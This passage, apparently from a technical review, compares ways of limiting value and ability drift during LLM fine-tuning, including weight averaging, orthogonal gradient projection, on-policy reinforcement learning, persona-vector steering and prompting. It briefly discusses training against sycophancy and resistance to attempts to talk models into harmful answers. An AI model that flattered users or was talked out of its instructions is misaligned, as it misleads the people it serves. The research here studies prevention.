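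The centre has a similar problem. If it is at 0.4 for security and the successful vectors also average 0.4, it should not move. But with $\alpha = 0.5$, the printed rule moves it to 0.6, and then further out in the next round if the successful vectors again average the same as the centre.

A standard version would use weighted averages, $(1-\alpha)\mu_t + \alpha\bar v$ for the centre and $(1-\alpha)\Sigma_t + \alpha S + \epsilon I$ for the covariance. Chen and colleagues probably ran something like this and misprinted it, since the printed rule would soon produce samples well outside the range from −1 to 1. Anyone reproducing the search will have to guess which rule they used.

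### Averaging the old and new models

A much cheaper method is to train as usual and then average the new parameters with the old ones:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + w\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF compared well with more elaborate ways of preserving its abilities. They improved on this method by averaging different layers in different proportions.

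Averaging the original and fine-tuned parameters can reduce the damage from training more than it reduces the benefit. One reason is that some kinds of damage grow with the square of the change in the parameters, as in Springer and colleagues' approximation. If the benefit grows in proportion to the change, going halfway keeps half the benefit and only a quarter of the damage.

Averaging a model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning may still leave half of the value drift, because a small change in the parameters shifts the average stance of the model's answers roughly in proportion. Averaging would then help only if the averaged model kept most of what it had learned about the task. The method does have a clear advantage for preserving values, since nobody has to list the ones they want to keep.

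### Removing part of each update

Sun and colleagues designed orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA) to let a model learn to refuse harmful requests without losing general ability. The method uses 200 reference examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. For each kind, it calculates a gradient, the direction in which the model's loss on those examples rises fastest. It then removes any component along those directions from every safety update.

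If $g$ is the safety gradient and $u_1, \dots, u_m$ are reference directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, the update uses

$$\tilde g = g - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \langle g, u_j\rangle\,u_j$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, the safety gradient is (−3, 4), and the reference gradient is (1, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary step changes the parameters by (0.3, −0.4), which raises the loss on the reference examples by about 0.3. The projected gradient is (0, 4), so the step becomes (0, −0.4). The model still gets safer, and the loss on the reference examples doesn't change, at least for a very small step.

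Sun and colleagues describe the removed part as harmful, but the formula also removes parts that would help. If the safety gradient were (3, 4), an ordinary step would lower the reference loss by 0.3, and the projection would remove this improvement. A more selective rule would remove the overlap only when the two gradients conflict.

The directions also go out of date as the model changes, so the method recalculates them every 30 steps in SFT and every 5 in DPO. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.57% after ordinary DPO and 3.35% with regular recalculation. When the researchers calculated the directions only once, the model scored 1.50%, so protecting a fixed set of directions did not help on this test. This fits Springer and colleagues' argument that training can curve into directions it avoided at first, although SimpleQA measures factual recall and their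 argument is about safety.

### Five ways to do the same safety training

Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the models to refuse 10,000 harmful requests, then ran four safety tests and six tests of knowledge, instruction following and robustness. The table gives plain averages of their published scores after SFT.

| Training | Llama, safety | Llama, ability | Qwen, safety | Qwen, ability |
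|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 49.3 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| Standard SFT | 79.8 | 47.0 | 85.4 | 53.7 |
| SFT, then averaging | 69.9 | 48.7 | 73.6 | 55.5 |
| SFT with LoRA | 77.7 | 45.6 | 88.1 | 52.5 |
| SFT with general data mixed in | 65.2 | 46.5 | 68.4 | 52.0 |
| SFT with OGPSA | 80.1 | 48.7 | 83.1 | 55.7 |

Averaging and OGPSA recovered about the same amount of ability, but averaging lost much of the benefit of safety training. On StrongReject, which tests whether a model resists attempts to talk it into harmful answers, averaging lost about half of the improvement that SFT had made. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, it recovered about two-thirds of the drop that SFT had caused. The share recovered was larger than the share lost, but the result was a little worse than the simple argument about squares predicts for a halfway mix.

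Mixing in general data did badly, which is surprising because it worked well for InstructGPT. The difference may be due to which data was added. Ouyang and colleagues mixed in text from GPT-3's original training data, while Sun and colleagues used the top-rated answers in UltraFeedback. Those answers are new material for the model to imitate, unlike the model's own answers, which Shi and colleagues used.

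LoRA preserved less ability here than standard SFT did, although it is popular partly because people expect it to disturb a model less. The comparison isn't quite fair, since LoRA's learning rate was 100 times as high. LoRA normally uses a higher rate than standard SFT, but a smaller increase might have done less damage.

OGPSA's headline result is less reliable than the table of scores behind it. Adding OGPSA to SFT followed by DPO raised the "average gain" over the original model from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. This figure averages the percentage change on ten tests, so a test with very low starting scores can dominate it. Qwen's SimpleQA score rose from 0.53% to 3.03%, which accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points. Llama's rose from 0.28% to 3.28%, which accounts for more than the whole gain. With plain averages, OGPSA raised ability by 3.2 points for Qwen and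 4.9 for Llama, with almost no change in safety. These are still good results, but they are reported without margins of error.

Sun and colleagues also got an odd result on SimpleQA when they replaced the reference examples with 200 school mathematics problems. The model scored 3.44% after SFT, almost as high as with the examples of truthful answers and far above the 0.79% for standard SFT, even though mathematics problems can't contain the facts that SimpleQA covers. Perhaps safety training makes the model less willing to commit to an answer, and the reference examples preserve that willingness. Counting refusals on SimpleQA would test this.

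Training took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, 1 hour 49 minutes with standard SFT, and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in.

### Could projection protect values?

Sun and colleagues didn't measure expressed values, but a developer could adapt their method to protect those values. For example, a hospital training a model on exam questions could collect a few hundred answers that leave decisions to the patient and use them as the reference set. During training, the projection would remove the part of each update that affected those answers.

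The results so far suggest that the choice of reference examples would matter. In one test with DPO, a reference set of helpful answers alone did little for SimpleQA (1.94%), while truthful answers alone raised it to 3.17% but lowered IFEval from 63.2% to 61.7%. Using both as separate directions gave the best balance. A hospital that protected only self-direction might therefore fail to protect benevolence, so it would need a reference set for each value it cared about. Adding a direction takes fairly little compute, since each needs only one more gradient every few steps. But removing the overlap with these directions might also remove some of what the model needs to learn the task. If the exam answers all give orders, the update that teaches the pharmacology will partly coincide with the one that teaches the tone.

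### Learning from the model's own answers

PPO and GRPO are on-policy methods, meaning the model learns from answers it writes itself. In the simplest case, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise.

A small calculation shows why this might preserve values. Suppose a model can answer a question about warfarin in four ways, with the made-up probabilities in the second column.

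| Answer | Before training | Closest model that is always right | After copying a textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, leaves a choice | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Right, gives an order | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Wrong, leaves a choice | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, gives an order | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

Many models would always answer correctly. The one with the smallest KL divergence from the original drops the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their old proportions. It leaves the patient a choice 75% of the time, as before, and its divergence is $-\ln 0.4$, or 0.92. SFT on a textbook of orders only also produces a model that is always right, but that model never leaves the patient a choice, and its divergence is $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.30.

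Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that on-policy reinforcement learning tends towards solutions closer to the original model. They found that it preserved earlier abilities better than SFT when both performed similarly on the new task, and that forgetting depended on the KL divergence from the original model on that task. Amazon researchers report that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also preserves a model's safety behaviour.

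Neither result is about values like self-direction, and the calculation above assumes that answers that leave a choice are right as often as answers that give an order. Suppose instead that the four probabilities were 0.20, 0.20, 0.55 and 0.05. The original model would still leave a choice 75% of the time, but the closest model that was always right would do so only 50% of the time. The reward would have taught the model to give orders more often because answers that give an order happened to be right more often.

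Ordinary reinforcement learning also may not find the solution closest to the original model. It often strengthens whichever right answer the model already gave most often, so a mild tendency can become a fixed habit. And it doesn't limit drift when the reward itself favours a value, as the large shifts under PPO in some of Bhatia and colleagues' runs suggest.

The other limitation is that a model gets no reward to learn from if it never writes the right answer. Zhu and colleagues' models likewise learned little of the news from on-policy distillation. A hospital could use on-policy training to make a chatbot better at applying what it knows, but would need another method to teach it about a new drug. One candidate is self-distillation with a frozen teacher, which Kaplan and colleagues used to protect old facts.

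### Steering the model during training

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventing an unwanted trait by pushing the model towards that trait during training. The researchers collect answers that show a trait, such as sycophancy, and answers that don't. They subtract the model's average activations on the second group from those on the first to get a persona vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the trait.

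Subtracting this vector from the activations while a model answers weakens the trait but can also make the answers worse. The alternative is to add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. If the training data would teach the model to flatter, the added vector already produces the flattery, so fitting the data requires less change to the parameters in that direction.

Suppose the amount of a trait in a model's answers is $b + s$, where $b$ comes from the parameters and $s$ from an added vector, and the training data shows the trait at a level of 0.6. Training starts from $b = 0$ and lowers the loss $(b + s - 0.6)^2$. If researchers add no vector, $b$ rises to 0.6 and the trait stays in the model. With $s = 0.6$, the loss is already zero, so $b$ stays at 0 and the trait disappears when researchers remove the vector. With $s = 1$, training pushes $b$ down to −0.4, so after they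 remove the vector, the model shows less of the trait than it did before training.

The developer therefore needs to know roughly how strong the trait is in the data. The same vectors can help, because the developer can use them before fine-tuning to flag training examples likely to cause an unwanted shift.

In the main experiments, the method limited how much training on flawed data increased evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Extending it to Schwartz's values would require a vector for each value that might drift. VISA's rewriter could help create these vectors, since it can write two versions of an answer with nearly the same facts but different values. The difference between the model's activations on the two versions should then reflect the values more than the subject. But if the vector for conformity also contained some medical knowledge, adding the vector during training could stop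 the model from learning that knowledge.

### Prompting first

The last option is to let the values drift and correct them with a prompt. Zhang and colleagues recommend trying the least resource-intensive methods first, starting with a prompt, then step-by-step reasoning, then fine-tuning, and finally more pre-training. They consider a method sufficient if it moves a value by more than a threshold based on typical differences between countries in the World Values Survey.

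They measured how far each method moved each of Schwartz's ten values in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and recommended a method for each of the 20 cases. They then checked the recommendations on a different dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Recommended method | Cases | Cases where a prompt was enough on the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 12 | 12 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | 5 | 4 |
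| More pre-training | 1 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the recommendation matched the least resource-intensive method that worked in 14 of the 20 cases (70%). But a prompt was enough in 17, so a developer who always started with a prompt would have been right more often. The results support trying a prompt first and give little reason to run the diagnosis.

They also weaken the claim that prompting is "futile" for deeply rooted values such as power. The paper's table recommends fine-tuning to change power in Qwen, but the text reports that a prompt moved it from 0.44 to 0.85 and says a prompt should be enough in this case. For stimulation in Llama, one table recommends a prompt and another recommends fine-tuning. Using the prompt recommendation would have raised the match rate to 15 of 20. Only tradition resisted prompts in both models.

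The formulas measure the size of a value shift but not its direction, so a prompt that moved a value the wrong way could pass. They also divide the effect of fine-tuning by the number of training examples, but Zhang and colleagues presumably reported the undivided shifts. The reported shifts go up to 1.0, and for a divided shift to be that large, a score that runs from 0 to 1 would have to move by hundreds of points.

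A larger problem is that changing a model's survey answers may not change the advice it gives. Arora and colleagues did change the values in written answers with system prompts, but Choi and colleagues found that prompted models matched their value profiles less closely than trained models did. A prompt also has to be included in every conversation, and a user may be able to talk the model out of following it.

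Prompting is still the sensible first step for the hospital because it takes very little effort to try. The hospital could fine-tune the chatbot on pharmacology, add an instruction to leave decisions to the patient, and test the result on real questions. The instruction would correct the tone without further training, but it wouldn't restore a warning about blood tests if the model had lost it.

### Comparing the methods

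The table lists what each method protected in tests, which is often less than it might protect in principle. It also lists what each method requires beyond ordinary fine-tuning.

| Method | What it protected | Models tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive value search | Values on four dimensions, though the gain may be chance | Qwen3-0.6B and 8B | Many rewritten datasets, trial trainings and value tests |
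| Averaging old and new parameters | Ability | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Almost no computation, but much of the new training is lost |
| Mixing in general data | A few abilities, but not average ability | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | More than twice the training time, and weaker safety training |
| OGPSA | Ability, during safety training | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 7B | About 60% more training time, and a reference set for each thing to protect |
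| On-policy reinforcement learning | Ability and safety behaviour | Language models and robot-control models | Many sampled answers, a reliable way to check them, and little new knowledge |
| Steering during training | Resistance to evil, sycophancy and hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | A vector for each trait, and access to the model's activations |
| Prompting first | Values in survey answers, by correcting them afterwards | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B | A longer prompt in every conversation |
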